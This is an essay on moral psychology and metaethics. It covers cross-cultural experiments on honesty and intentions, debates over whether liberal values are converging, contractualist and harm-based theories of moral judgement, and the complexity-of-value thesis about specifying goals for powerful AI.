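The sites differ widely. Among people who also took part in an experiment, 40 of 76 in Lovu listed honesty as a mark of a good person, compared with 1 of 76 in inland Tanna. Each person could name only five things, and people tend to name whatever causes trouble locally. The lists are therefore better evidence of which virtues people have on their minds than of which acts they would accept, and the low count in inland Tanna doesn't mean that people there approve of lying.

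In the experiment, people secretly allocated coins between themselves or their community and a distant stranger, following rules that relied on their honesty. Those who had listed honesty or dishonesty were slightly more likely to play by the rules, so the lists have some connection with behaviour, but religious beliefs predicted honest play better than the lists did.

### How much intentions matter

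Two societies can agree that theft is wrong and still disagree about whether someone who took the wrong bag by mistake deserves blame. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) told 322 people in ten societies short stories about a man who hit someone, poisoned a well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions he did it on purpose or had a motive, and in others he did it by accident or had a reason not to do it. People then rated how bad the act was, whether he should be punished, and what others would think of him.

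Overall, intent multiplied the odds of a harsher judgement by five. If an accident had an even chance of reaching a given level of condemnation, the same act done on purpose would have about an 83% chance. But the effect varied by act, with intent multiplying the odds by 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo. The effect also varied by society. It was largest in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa, and was not significant overall among the Himba of southern Africa or on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

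In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a post on the Cognition and Culture website, the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that these answers are comparable. He points out that the Yasawans judged every act equally mildly, even poisoning a well, and suggests that they may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. The theft in the story also took place among strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know each other and find it more acceptable to steal from tourist resorts than from people in their village. Clark Barrett replied that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories. That is a large concession, because people who imagine different acts may be applying the same moral rule.

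Barrett later moved closer to this view. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) argues that people everywhere consider intentions in some situations and ignore them in others. In Madagascar, people think incest brings disaster on the community whether or not the couple knew they were related. But the same people distinguish carefully between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident and on purpose. American law holds the owner of a wild animal responsible for any damage it does, whatever the owner intended. People in all ten societies of the 2016 study thought that self-defence reduced a man's blame for hitting someone.

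Revenge is one of the situations where intentions often matter least. In many societies with blood feuds, a family may avenge a death even if the killing was an accident. Of 38 societies with relevant records, 16 had some rule that imposed the same penalty for deliberate and accidental harm, usually in cases of killing. Barrett and Saxe suggest that such rules can compensate victims and restore peace without anyone having to decide who was to blame. Similarly, Americans sometimes make a company pay for an accident that nobody there could have foreseen.

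Barrett and Saxe are right that no known society ignores intentions altogether, but they go too far in saying that most of the variation is between situations rather than societies. In the 2016 results, the effect of intent varied about as much between societies as between types of wrongdoing. Barrett and Saxe also cite a larger figure for how societies differ from story to story, but it measures how harshly people judged each story, not how much they cared about intentions.

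Some of the remaining differences could come from one rule. People who depend on scarce water may think that anyone who puts anything in a well is reckless, so they blame a man who poisons it by mistake. A Californian might agree if he lived there. But Barrett and Saxe list several conditions under which intentions matter less, such as when a group is responsible, when the act is inherently dangerous, or when it breaks a taboo about food or sex, and they do not provide a single rule that covers all the cases.

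*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn an act less if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities accepted it. This shared pattern produces different judgements, since each group is most concerned about what happens nearby. The effect of authority is further evidence against Joyce's special moral sense.

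### Whether liberal values are spreading because they are true

The evidence so far mostly describes values at a single time, but values also change. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that the direction of change is evidence for moral realism. He says that societies all over the world have become more liberal over the last few centuries, meaning that they have come to treat people as moral equals, respect the individual and oppose needless violence and coercion. Governments abolished slavery and judicial torture, women won the vote, and empires gave up their colonies. These reforms addressed different issues in countries with very different traditions, yet they all went in the same direction.

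Genetic evolution is much too slow to explain this, and if culture merely drifted, different societies should have drifted in different directions. Huemer's explanation is that people can see some moral truths in spite of their biases. A few reformers who are less biased than their neighbours notice that something is wrong and persuade others, and the next generation starts from there. If he is right, realists have a good answer to Mackie. They can say that past disagreement came from bias and is shrinking as people overcome that bias.

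Nathan Cofnas replies that two other processes, self-interest and empathy, explain the trend. Most people in a society of slaves, serfs and lords would be better off with equal rights, so they have a reason to support liberal values whether or not those values are true. And as societies grow richer and suppress violence, people feel safer and find it easier to sympathise with outsiders. Cofnas thinks that empathy evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth, so moral beliefs that depend on it are open to debunking. He concludes that convergence on liberal values would not in itself support either moral realism or anti-realism.

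Self-interest explains why enslaved people wanted freedom better than it explains why British voters who owned no slaves campaigned for abolition. The explanation for those voters has to be mostly empathy. A realist can say that empathy helped them learn what slavery was like, but this reply still relies on the belief that suffering is bad, which debunkers also attack. So the history of abolition doesn't settle the dispute between Street and the realists.

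Powerful countries also spread liberal values. Japanese women first voted in a national election in 1946, under American occupation, although Japanese reformers had campaigned for this for decades. When a strong country promotes its values abroad, their spread is weak evidence that people there discovered them independently. Huemer's argument is strongest where societies reached the same conclusion without much contact or pressure, but the modern world has few clear cases of this.

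### Whether values are converging at all

Huemer and Cofnas assume that societies are converging. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), using surveys from 1981 to 2022 that asked more than 400,000 people in 76 countries about their values. Overall, countries' values moved further apart. They diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, as rich Western countries became less like the rest of the world. However, countries in the same region became more alike.

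The pattern is clear in answers to seven of the survey questions, on how important it is for children to be obedient and whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified. People in Europe, Oceania and the Americas gave steadily more permissive answers over the period, while answers elsewhere were more stable.

Countries can diverge while all moving in the same direction. Suppose acceptance of divorce rises from 4 to 7 on a ten-point scale in one country and from 3 to 4 in another. Both have become more liberal, but the gap between them has grown from 1 to 3. Huemer could say that the rest of the world is following the West more slowly, but he would need to say how long catching up should take. Otherwise his explanation would fit any survey result. Where answers are stable, there is no sign yet that people are following the West.

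Four decades is also a short time compared with the centuries Huemer has in mind, and the surveys included no question about whether slavery should return. The questions on which countries diverged most are largely about sex, family and death, and countries have long disagreed more about these than about cheating. In a supplement to their study, Curry and colleagues describe an analysis of surveys from about 90 countries, in which a person's country explained 9% of the variation in views on cooperative matters such as lying, and 22% on reproductive matters such as homosexuality. Societies may therefore be converging in their views on slavery and torture while diverging on sex. A realist who accepts this has to explain why people are discovering the truth about one subject and not the other, or give up the claim that liberal views about sex are part of that truth.

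Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries with similar incomes per person have tended to hold similar values throughout the period. This fits Cofnas's explanation well, since he expects values to follow prosperity. It doesn't rule out Huemer's, because people in rich countries also have more education and more freedom to criticise tradition.

But prosperity does not have the same effect everywhere. According to *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024), a press release about the study, incomes in Hong Kong and Canada grew by similar amounts between 2000 and 2020, yet acceptance of homosexuality rose faster in Canada. The importance people placed on teaching children to work hard fell in Canada and rose in Hong Kong. Neither the discovery of moral truth nor growing wealth explains these differences without an account of local traditions. The growing similarity between neighbouring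 countries suggests that people also pick up values from those around them.

Disagreement can also grow within a country. American election surveys show that political views became more polarised between 1988 and 2024, mostly between 2008 and 2020, even though Americans share a government and have access to much the same information.

The World Values Survey has scheduled its eighth wave for 2024 to 2026, which will show whether the divergence has continued. The most useful results would come from countries where wealth and safety have moved in the opposite direction from education and free debate. If tolerance rose in places that had become freer but poorer and more dangerous, that would be hard to reconcile with Cofnas's explanation. If it fell there, Huemer would have to explain why fewer people recognized a moral truth when they were freer to argue about it.

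## Experiments testing whether one rule underlies moral judgement

Surveys of many societies can show which values people share, but not how people get from those values to a particular judgement. Two groups of psychologists each think people mostly use a single rule. According to resource-rational contractualism, people try to work out what everyone affected would agree to. According to the theory of dyadic morality, developed by Kurt Gray and colleagues, they look for a victim. Both theories compete with moral foundations theory, according to which people have several separate moral concerns.

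### Three ways to approximate an agreement

Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, argue that the ideal way to settle a conflict of interests is for everyone affected to negotiate. People rarely have the time for this, so they use quicker and easier methods that usually give a similar answer. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time and mental effort.

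Suppose a stranger offers Hank $1,000 to paint his neighbour's front door blue while she is away and nobody can reach her. She would dislike a blue door, but would put up with it for $200. Hank could decide what to do in three ways:

- **Following a rule:** People may not alter other people's property, so Hank refuses. This takes almost no thought.
- **Weighing outcomes:** Hank would gain $1,000 and his neighbour would suffer $200 worth of annoyance, so painting the door leaves them $800 better off between them. Hank accepts, and nothing in this calculation tells him to share the money.
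- **Imagining a negotiation:** The neighbour would want at least $200. If she and Hank bargained as equals, they would split the other $800, so he paints the door and gives her $600.

Psychologists call the third method virtual bargaining. The rule gives a poor answer here, but if the stranger had offered only $210, following it would have cost Hank and his neighbour $10 between them. If Hank would pay $50 to avoid the effort of imagining the negotiation, he should follow the rule for any offer below $250 and think harder about larger ones.

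If Hank gives his neighbour's welfare the weight she would insist on, weighing outcomes brings him closer to what the two of them would agree to. Levine and colleagues think people negotiate these weights all the time, usually without saying so. An employee who is annoyed because his boss celebrated a colleague's birthday and ignored his own is asking for his welfare to count for more. The weights also depend on the setting. A kindergarten teacher puts his pupils first at school and his elderly parents first when he visits them in the holidays, which makes sense if he has in effect agreed to look after the children only during working hours.

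Weighing outcomes and reaching agreement can still give different answers. If ten tokens are worth $1 each to one person and $2 each to another, giving them all to the second person produces the highest total, $20, but the first person would never agree to that. Bargaining theory predicts five tokens each, for a total of $15, which is probably closer to what most people would call fair.

In Greene's dual-process theory, rules and calculations of welfare compete, whereas Levine and colleagues treat both as shortcuts to the same agreement. They predict that people will drop a rule when the situation is unusual, when a lot is at stake, or when they suspect that they personally would do better by renegotiating. The claim that a single principle generates both is bold, because it implies that people who seem to follow quite different moral theories are approximating the same agreement.

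### Whether people imagine what others would agree to

The story of the painted door comes from experiments by Sydney Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner and others, which Le Pargneux reviews. In one version, a stranger offers a man $1 million to paint his neighbour's house blue without permission. Many people thought he could accept if the money was enough to compensate the neighbour. They were more willing to allow this if the story described the neighbour as reasonable. They also thought it better to pay the neighbour than to give the money to charity or to the victim of a similar intrusion. That is hard to explain if people only weigh outcomes, since a charity might do more good with the money.

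Le Pargneux and colleagues found something similar when real lottery tickets were at stake. A player could produce extra tickets by destroying another player's ticket without permission. Most people thought it was best to destroy the ticket and split the extra ones with its owner. They preferred this to leaving the ticket alone, keeping everything, or giving a third player extra tickets that were worth more.

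A less attractive implication of the theory is that people with more bargaining power should get a better deal. Le Pargneux and Cushman tested this in five experiments with 3,025 people, reported in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank has more to lose if neither goes, so his bargaining position is weaker. In stories like this, people thought it less appropriate for the weaker party to ask the stronger one to do the unpleasant job than the other way round. They also judged a refusal more harshly when it came from the weaker party.

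These results fit contractualism, but they also fit the simpler idea that whoever benefits most should do the work. Frank's bargaining position is weak because he stands to gain so much from an agreement, so both ideas make the same prediction. The results also depended only on who had the advantage, not on how big it was. That looks more like a rule of thumb than a calculation of what two bargainers would settle for, although Levine and colleagues would expect people to use a rule of thumb for everyday favours.

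### Raising the stakes

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that people make more effort when more is at stake. Wu, Ren and colleagues tested this in *Resource-rational moral judgment* on 200 people, 50 in each of four groups. Two groups read about a doctor with ten patients in line. The simple rule is to treat people in the order they arrive, but the first in line was never the most seriously ill. One group read a low-stakes version, in which symptoms ranged from mild to moderate, and the other a high-stakes version, in which they ranged from moderate to severe. The other two groups read that a stranger had offered Hank money to paint ten neighbours' doors, $50,000 in one version and $5 million in the other. Everyone then rated how acceptable it would be to follow the rule and to break it, from 1 to 7.

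| Average rating | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient in line first | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Accept the stranger's offer | 4.4 | 5.3 |

All four ratings moved in the predicted direction. Wu and colleagues also asked how much Hank should give his neighbours if he accepted the offer. When the offer was $5 million, many answers clustered around half of it, as virtual bargaining predicts. When it was $50,000, answers did not cluster around half, and more people suggested small sums that would barely cover the damage.

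The change in how people rated turning the stranger away is weak evidence, because it would not have been statistically significant in a two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction. Even when Hank could earn $5 million, people on average rated refusing the money as more acceptable than taking it.

A bigger problem is that raising the stakes changes what people have reason to do, as well as how hard they have reason to think. If Hank gives away half the money, each neighbour gets $2,500 in one version and $250,000 in the other. Someone who imagined the negotiation in both versions would be much more confident that the neighbours would agree in the second. Someone who always weighed outcomes might think that making a patient wait matters more when the illness is severe. The results also fit threshold deontology, the view that people should follow moral rules until following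 them has bad enough consequences.

Wu and colleagues gave the same stories to three language models that newer ones have since overtaken. GPT-4's rating for treating someone other than the first patient rose from 3.4 to 4.8 when the stakes were higher, much as people's did. A model of that kind does about the same amount of computation for each number it prints, so it saved little or no effort when the stakes were low. It may have learned the pattern from what people write. So a shift in ratings is not enough to show that people or models are rationing effort. Wu and colleagues suggest limiting people's time in future work, which would be a better test because it changes how much people can think without changing the story.

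Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, studied how individuals differ. They varied the stakes in a case that people could judge either by a standard rule or by virtual bargaining, and fitted a mathematical model to the answers. About a third of the participants followed the rule when the stakes were low and switched to virtual bargaining when they were high. Another third always followed the rule, and the rest always used virtual bargaining. A model in which people think harder when less is at stake did not fit the data.

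Only about a third of people switched from following the rule to bargaining as the stakes rose, which is the theory's distinctive prediction. Levine and colleagues could say that the others were being efficient too. People who always bargain may find it easy to imagine a negotiation and so have no reason to save the effort, while people who always follow the rule may find it hard and might switch only for a larger sum. That may be true, but it needs testing if it is to be more than a way of rescuing the theory. If it is true, people who always bargain should fall back on the rule when they are in a hurry, and people who always follow the rule should give it up at some higher stake.

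The answer also matters for whether their disagreement is fundamental. If the people who follow the rule are only saving effort, they would agree with the people who bargain after enough thought. But some of them may believe that Hank needs his neighbour's actual consent, not just a guess about what she would say, and they could still tell him to refuse after thinking about it for a long time. The proportions that Trujillo and colleagues found don't show how many of the people who follow the rule are of each kind.

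### Objections to the agreement theory

In June 2026, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on Levine and colleagues' theory. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory has more exceptions than they admit, including moral judgements about animals and people not yet born. Levine and colleagues had already acknowledged that it doesn't explain why people condemn acts with no victim, why they admire courage and prudence for their own sake, or why parents feel a duty to their children, who have almost no bargaining power as infants.

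Asking what a cow would agree to if it could talk is one way to try to include animals, but the cow would get a terrible deal because it has nothing to offer except itself and nowhere else to go. It would do better only if the bargainers had to treat it as an equal, and then that requirement, rather than the bargaining, would be protecting it.

The same difficulty comes up when both parties are human. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, object that the theory conflates two philosophical traditions. In the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, self-interested people make whatever deal their bargaining power allows, while in that of Immanuel Kant, people look for terms they can justify to one another as equals.

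A theory that explains moral judgements by what people would agree to can never be proved wrong if researchers choose which kind of agreement counts after hearing the judgements. Suppose a man with plenty of water meets a traveller who is dying of thirst. If the two bargain in that situation, he can charge her nearly everything she owns. If everyone in the region agreed on a general rule for such meetings, they might set a modest price. People who didn't know which of the two they would be might require him to give the water away.

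Levine and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their example is a worker who accepts very low pay and terrible conditions because he has no better option. Many people think this is wrong, but bargaining theory implies that it is acceptable. They suggest that egalitarian judgements might come from a bargain across all of society, in which people sometimes have the advantage and sometimes don't. That is plausible, but the theory then needs a rule for when people imagine the wider bargain. Malter and Metcalfe's finding that most people judged a supposedly rational outcome immoral is a problem for the theory only if the theory implies that those people should have had the narrow bargain in mind.

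Kardos, in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, doubts that the amount of thinking people can do determines which method they use. The footbridge dilemma supports him, because many people refuse to push the stranger even though six lives are at stake, which is far more serious than anything in the stories about paint. Levine and colleagues could reply that people have thought about it and realised that the stranger would never agree, but that doesn't explain why most people accept flipping the switch.

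The most damaging objection is that the same experiments might support a different principle. In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier point out that other moral theories can be combined with resource rationality in the same way. For instance, people might ultimately judge actions by which has the best consequences overall. They would still follow rules to save effort and calculate when it mattered, as Levine and colleagues predict. They might also ask what a neighbour would accept, because that is a good way to find out how much a blue door would bother her.

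The best evidence against this alternative is that people think Hank should pay his neighbour and not a charity. A consequentialist can answer that everyone feels more secure when people compensate those they have wronged. This answer is reasonable, but it shows that the idea of shortcuts rules out little. If people only approximate an ideal, any judgement that doesn't match it can be explained as a shortcut, whatever the ideal is.

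In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), Levine and colleagues welcome the commentaries for clarifying the theory's limits and use them to revise it. They had never claimed that the theory explained every part of moral psychology. That limited scope makes the theory more believable, but it also means that a single principle would not be enough, since at least one more would be needed to cover children, animals and acts without victims.

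### The theory that people look for harm

Gray's theory is most ambitious in its account of acts without victims. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018), Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that people have a mental template of wrongdoing, in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The more closely an act fits this template, the more immoral it seems. Only the person judging the act needs to perceive the harm.

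The obvious counterexamples are the stories that Jonathan Haidt and others wrote to be offensive but harmless, such as the one about the man and the dead chicken. In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward reported five studies in which people perceived victims or suffering even in supposedly harmless wrongs. People seemed to do this automatically, which is some evidence that they hadn't just invented a victim afterwards to justify their disgust.

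Jake Womick, Gray and colleagues applied the theory to politics in *Moral Disagreement across Politics Is Explained by Different Assumptions about Who Is Most Vulnerable to Harm* (2024). Over eight studies, they developed a short questionnaire asking people how vulnerable they think four groups of targets are: the environment, marginalised people such as immigrants, powerful people such as police officers, and the divine. Liberals tended to see some targets as very vulnerable and others as hardly vulnerable, while conservatives saw people as more alike in how easily they could be hurt. These assumptions helped explain why the two sides disagreed about abortion, immigration, policing and sacrilege.

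If Womick and colleagues are right, liberals and conservatives have the same morality but different beliefs about who is likely to be harmed. Two people arguing about the police may both want to protect whoever is in danger, but one is thinking of the suspect and the other of the officer. Some of that disagreement is factual, and statistics on who gets hurt could reduce it.

Two people may agree about everything an early embryo can and can't feel and still disagree about whether aborting it harms anyone. Calling the embryo vulnerable is then very close to saying that it matters morally, so their disagreement about vulnerability is their moral disagreement in other words. Similarly, many believers think God is all-powerful, so when they say that blasphemy harms God, they may mean only that it is a serious wrong.

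The studies also leave open whether beliefs about vulnerability shape moral judgements or the other way round. A person might oppose a pipeline because she thinks rivers are fragile, or might call rivers fragile because she opposes the pipeline. An experiment could test this by changing what people believe about a victim's vulnerability, say by telling them that a species recovers quickly from hunting, and seeing whether their moral judgement changes too.

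In the revenge case, the theory explains disagreement about the insult quite well. A Montenegrin villager and a Londoner could disagree about whether an insult harms a man's sister, and both could be right about their own surroundings, since in the village a woman with a damaged reputation might lose a chance to marry. The theory has more trouble explaining the duty to retaliate. Killing the man who insulted her fits the template of wrongdoing far better than the insult does, yet the villagers admired it. Gray has argued elsewhere that people who think of someone as a wrongdoer find it hard to see him as a victim. That may be why the villagers did not condemn the killing, but it doesn't explain why they thought it was required.

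### The evidence for several concerns

Haidt, Jesse Graham and other supporters of moral foundations theory trace each moral concern to a different problem our ancestors faced. As Le Pargneux summarises it, concern about care evolved to protect children, and concern about sanctity to avoid infectious disease. The original list also included fairness, loyalty and authority. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (2009), Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported that liberals gave care and fairness more weight than the other three concerns, while conservatives weighted all five more equally.

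Such questionnaires are weak evidence that the concerns are separate. People who care a lot about loyalty also tend to care about authority and sanctity, so the answers might reflect two broad outlooks rather than five foundations. Supporters of Gray's theory can also argue that people value loyalty and authority because they think disloyalty and disorder lead to harm.

Experiments are more convincing when they show that people judge two kinds of wrong differently. Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe found in *When Ignorance Is No Excuse* (2011) that intentions matter less when people judge incest and eating taboo foods than when they judge physical harm. Barrett and colleagues found a similar contrast between theft and breaking a food taboo in the ten societies they studied. If people judged both acts by looking for an intentional agent and a victim, intentions should matter for both.

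Gray and Jonathan Keeney have a good reply to many studies of this sort. In *Impure or Just Weird?* (2015), they showed that psychologists' stories about impurity tend to be stranger and less serious than their stories about harm, so people may be reacting to a story's oddness rather than to its impurity. This explanation works for sex with a dead chicken, but less well for food taboos, which are ordinary in much of the world. Intentions may still make less difference to the food taboo because people thought breaking it was a smaller offence.

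Suicide avoids that problem because it is obviously serious. For *Tainting the Soul* (2014), Joshua Rottman, Deborah Kelemen and Young asked American adults to read obituaries of people who had died by homicide or suicide. Perceived harm predicted how wrong participants thought the homicides were, but it did not significantly predict their judgements of the suicides, whether the harm was to the dead person, to others or to God. Participants condemned suicide more if they felt disgusted or believed that it tainted the soul.

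The researchers had asked participants about harm, and the answers didn't predict what people condemned. A defender of the harm theory could say that tainting a soul harms it, but this uses "harm" in a sense that the participants apparently did not.

This is the best evidence against a single rule based on harm, though it comes from one study in one country. It supports the view that disgust or purity has some influence of its own, but it doesn't support any particular list of foundations. Supporters of moral foundations theory have since split fairness into equality and proportionality, while morality-as-cooperation has seven categories and leaves purity out. If pluralists can add a concern whenever the existing ones fail to explain a judgement, their theory is at least as hard to refute as one that stretches the meaning of "harm".

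### What would count against a single rule

Both one-rule theories need inputs that are hard to observe. The agreement theory uses what people would accept and what they could get without a deal, and the harm theory uses how much harm they perceive. If a psychologist collects judgements of ten acts and then uses those judgements to decide how harmful each act must have seemed, the harm theory will fit all ten. It would have fitted them just as well if every judgement had been the opposite.

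Asking people to rate the harm is only slightly better if they use "harmful" to mean "bad". A psychologist could instead ask for predictions that don't depend on moral views, such as how many people will be ill, poorer or unhappy in a year's time because of the act. If two groups made the same predictions but still disagreed about whether the act was wrong, defenders of the harm theory would have to identify some other harm that the groups disagreed about. If they could point only to something like a stained soul or an offended flag, they would be using "harm" to mean whatever people object to.

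The agreement theory is easier to test because it makes a prediction about mistakes. If rules are shortcuts to an agreement, people's judgements should get closer to that agreement as they think harder. Researchers could measure what each person in a story would accept, work out the bargain, and then give one group of judges ten seconds and another ten minutes. If the group with more time gave judgements further from the bargain, that would be strong evidence against the idea that people are trying to approximate it. Researchers would also have to specify beforehand whether they meant a bargain between the people in the story or a general rule for everyone.

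Cases where agreement and harm point in opposite directions could test both theories together:

| Case | Agreement theory | Harm theory |
|---|---|---|
| Two adults freely agree to a bare-knuckle fight, and both get hurt | Acceptable | Wrong |
| A man secretly reads his flatmate's diary, and she never finds out or suffers for it | Wrong | Acceptable |

Each theory has a possible defence. The fight might upset other people who had no say in it, and the loss of privacy could count as a harm. Researchers could test these defences by asking people whether anyone else had a stake in the fight and whether the flatmate was any worse off. If the same people answered no to both questions and still condemned both acts, neither rule could account for both judgements.

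## Whether a simple principle can be inferred from what people judge and do

Supporters of a one-rule theory can fit almost any judgement if they can add inputs, exceptions and new kinds of harm. Computer scientists have a measure of the complexity this adds, called description length. It is the number of bits in something's shortest complete description, which they usually take to be the shortest computer program that prints it out. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short description, because a program can just print "01" half a million times. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

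A moral principle simplifies a record of people's values only if stating the principle and correcting its mistakes takes less space than the record itself. Suppose that each of 60 societies ranks the seven values of morality-as-cooperation in its own order. There are 5,040 possible orders, so it takes about 12.3 bits to specify one and about 740 bits to list all 60. Suppose also that a rule predicts each society's ranking from its circumstances and gets 50 of them right. Listing the ten exceptions with their correct rankings takes about 160 bits, so the rule saves space only if it can be stated in less than about 580 bits.

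That is about 72 characters of ordinary computer text. The rule "Rank first whichever kind of cooperation pays best where you live" has 65, which leaves only seven to define "pays best", too few for a complete description. For records with this little detail, a plain list would probably be shorter than any rule. A good rule would save space only if it also predicted thousands of finer judgements.

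### The thesis that values have no short description

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that human values have no short description. This thesis, known as the complexity of value, comes from the question of what goal to give a very powerful machine. Arbital's *Complexity of value* explains that a machine that had to do the right thing without learning more from humans would need to contain a lot of information about what they want. Any goal simple enough to write in a few lines of code would lead it badly astray.

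People seem to value many things for their own sake, which is the main evidence against a simple principle. The philosopher William Frankena listed life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, among others. The list might be shortened by treating some items as means to others. For example, people may want freedom only because it usually makes them happier. But a machine that cared only about happiness, and had enough power, could produce more of it by filling the universe with brains set to maximum happiness. Anyone who dislikes that outcome must value something besides happiness. A hedonist could reply that the dislike is just another intuition to distrust, so the argument works only against people who trust it.

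Arbital contrasts values with learning facts, which may come down to preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. That would explain why people who evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could go on to discover general relativity. If values have no similarly simple core, a machine that learns to handle some moral problems well may still fail on an unfamiliar one. A nearly complete description of values could also be worthless, for example if it covered everything that makes a life go well except that someone has to be conscious to enjoy it.

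Because there are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length can be shortened by even ten bits. Arbital concludes that we should expect attempts to reduce values to an elegant principle to fail. But this proportion holds for strings picked at random. A century of planetary positions would fill many pages, yet Newton's laws and a few starting numbers generate nearly all of them. Counting strings can't settle the dispute, which is about whether moral judgements are more like coin flips or planetary positions.

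As Arbital accepts, the thesis must also be restricted to descriptions that people could actually use. In principle, a very short program could rerun evolution many times and pick out a species like ours, with all its values. But that program would be useless, because it would need far too much computing power and would create billions of suffering creatures.

### One criterion and many drives

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, a 2007 essay reprinted on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains how values became complicated. Natural selection has a single criterion, how many copies of itself a gene leaves, but it did not produce people who care only about that. Such people would eat because food helps them reproduce, give up sweets as soon as sweets did more harm than good, and have no interest in sex with contraception.

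Such people are possible in principle, but they would need to know what causes reproductive success. Nobody had the concept of natural selection until the nineteenth century, and biologists took another hundred years to work out much of the detail. Long before there were humans, animals had brains that could learn from rewards but could not plan far ahead. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. No early brain could have followed that chain of reasoning, but an animal that liked the taste of sugar would eat the food anyway.

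Selection therefore produced many separate rewards, for eating, sex, helping siblings, making allies, winning arguments and so on. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get these rewards. This was a much smaller change than replacing all the rewards with a single goal. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire", which people pursue whether or not doing so leaves them more descendants.

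This is a good argument against inferring a simple psychology from a simple selection pressure, and it agrees with the view of Cosmides and colleagues that the mind contains many evolved systems. It is a weaker argument about description length, because several drives could still have a short description. A list of thirty drives, such as hunger, lust and love of one's children, would fit on a page. The description's length depends on how much detail each drive contains, which the essay doesn't try to measure.

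### Whether complicated drives mean complicated values

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, raised a different objection. Even if people have many drives, they might not endorse most of them after thinking carefully. Someone with Tourette's syndrome may curse at random, but nobody would count the cursing among that person's values. Wei Dai was not sure that people would keep even boredom if they could get rid of it, since they often wish they didn't get bored. Someone who already felt strongly that morality should be simple might discard nearly all of their drives.

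Defenders of the thesis answer that a brain holds so much information that it would be surprising if everything that matters in it came down to a short summary. Wei Dai replied that much of mathematics is simple, and that someone has to show that minds are different. Defenders also answer that some values persist because people use them to decide which values to keep, as a woman who loves her children and enjoys variety will do with those attitudes.

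The best answer is that even utilitarianism takes longer to state than it seems to, because "maximise happiness" relies on the reader already knowing what happiness is. To get a machine to follow utilitarianism, someone would have to define pleasure and pain precisely enough for the machine to recognise them in any brain, and say how to compare worlds that contain infinitely many people.

Wei Dai seems right that the evolutionary argument does not establish the thesis, because the argument is about drives and the thesis is about values. But his objection gives no reason to think that values are simple. It also suggests that how simple values are could differ between people. If people who like simple theories end up with simple values and everyone else doesn't, human values have no single description length. This leaves open whether reflection would make people's values more alike.

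DeepMind's AlphaZero shows how complicated preferences can come from a simple rule. The program learned chess by playing against itself, receiving 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. After training, it could evaluate almost any position, using millions of learned numbers that nobody could summarise in a few sentences. Reversing the sign of the reward would have produced a program that tried to lose and had completely different preferences. Perhaps people also start with a fairly simple system of rewards, and experience turns it into the complicated preferences of an adult.

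By the strict definition, AlphaZero's preferences are simple. The program generated its own experience, so anyone with the training code, the number that started its random choices and enough computing power could reproduce its preferences exactly. A complete description of an adult's values would also have to include what that person learned from parents, neighbours and enemies. However, a generating principle takes people's circumstances as given, so a short list of inborn rewards and a method of learning could count as a principle behind very complicated moralities.

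The comparison fails in an important way, because people often go on valuing for its own sake what they first learned to value as a means. AlphaZero ranks positions only as a means to winning, and lowers a position's rank as soon as its search shows that the position loses. The Montenegrin villager may have learned as a boy that revenge brings respect, but he may now think it right even where nobody would hear of it. If so, a description that mentions only the original reward leaves out something he cares about.

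The size of the human genome sets only a loose limit on how much of this can be inborn. The genome has about three billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each takes two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Most of the genome has little to do with the brain, and the part that affects what people want must be much smaller still. But even a thousandth of 750 megabytes would be 750,000 characters of text, about as much as a long novel.

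It also does not limit what people learn after birth. The Montenegrin and the Londoner have nearly the same genes, so most of the difference in their views on revenge must come from elsewhere. The genome is equally compatible with two possible sources: a few facts about police and neighbours, which a short rule turns into a judgement, or a long local tradition with no rule behind it.

### Why behaviour does not separate values from mistakes

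Even if researchers found a short rule that predicted everything people do, they might still not know what people value, because people make mistakes. Failing to reach a goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail. To infer values from behaviour, an observer has to decide which actions express what a person wants and which are errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour is not enough to settle this question. They divide a person into a reward function, which gives a number to every possible action in every situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, good and bad. They suppose that an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

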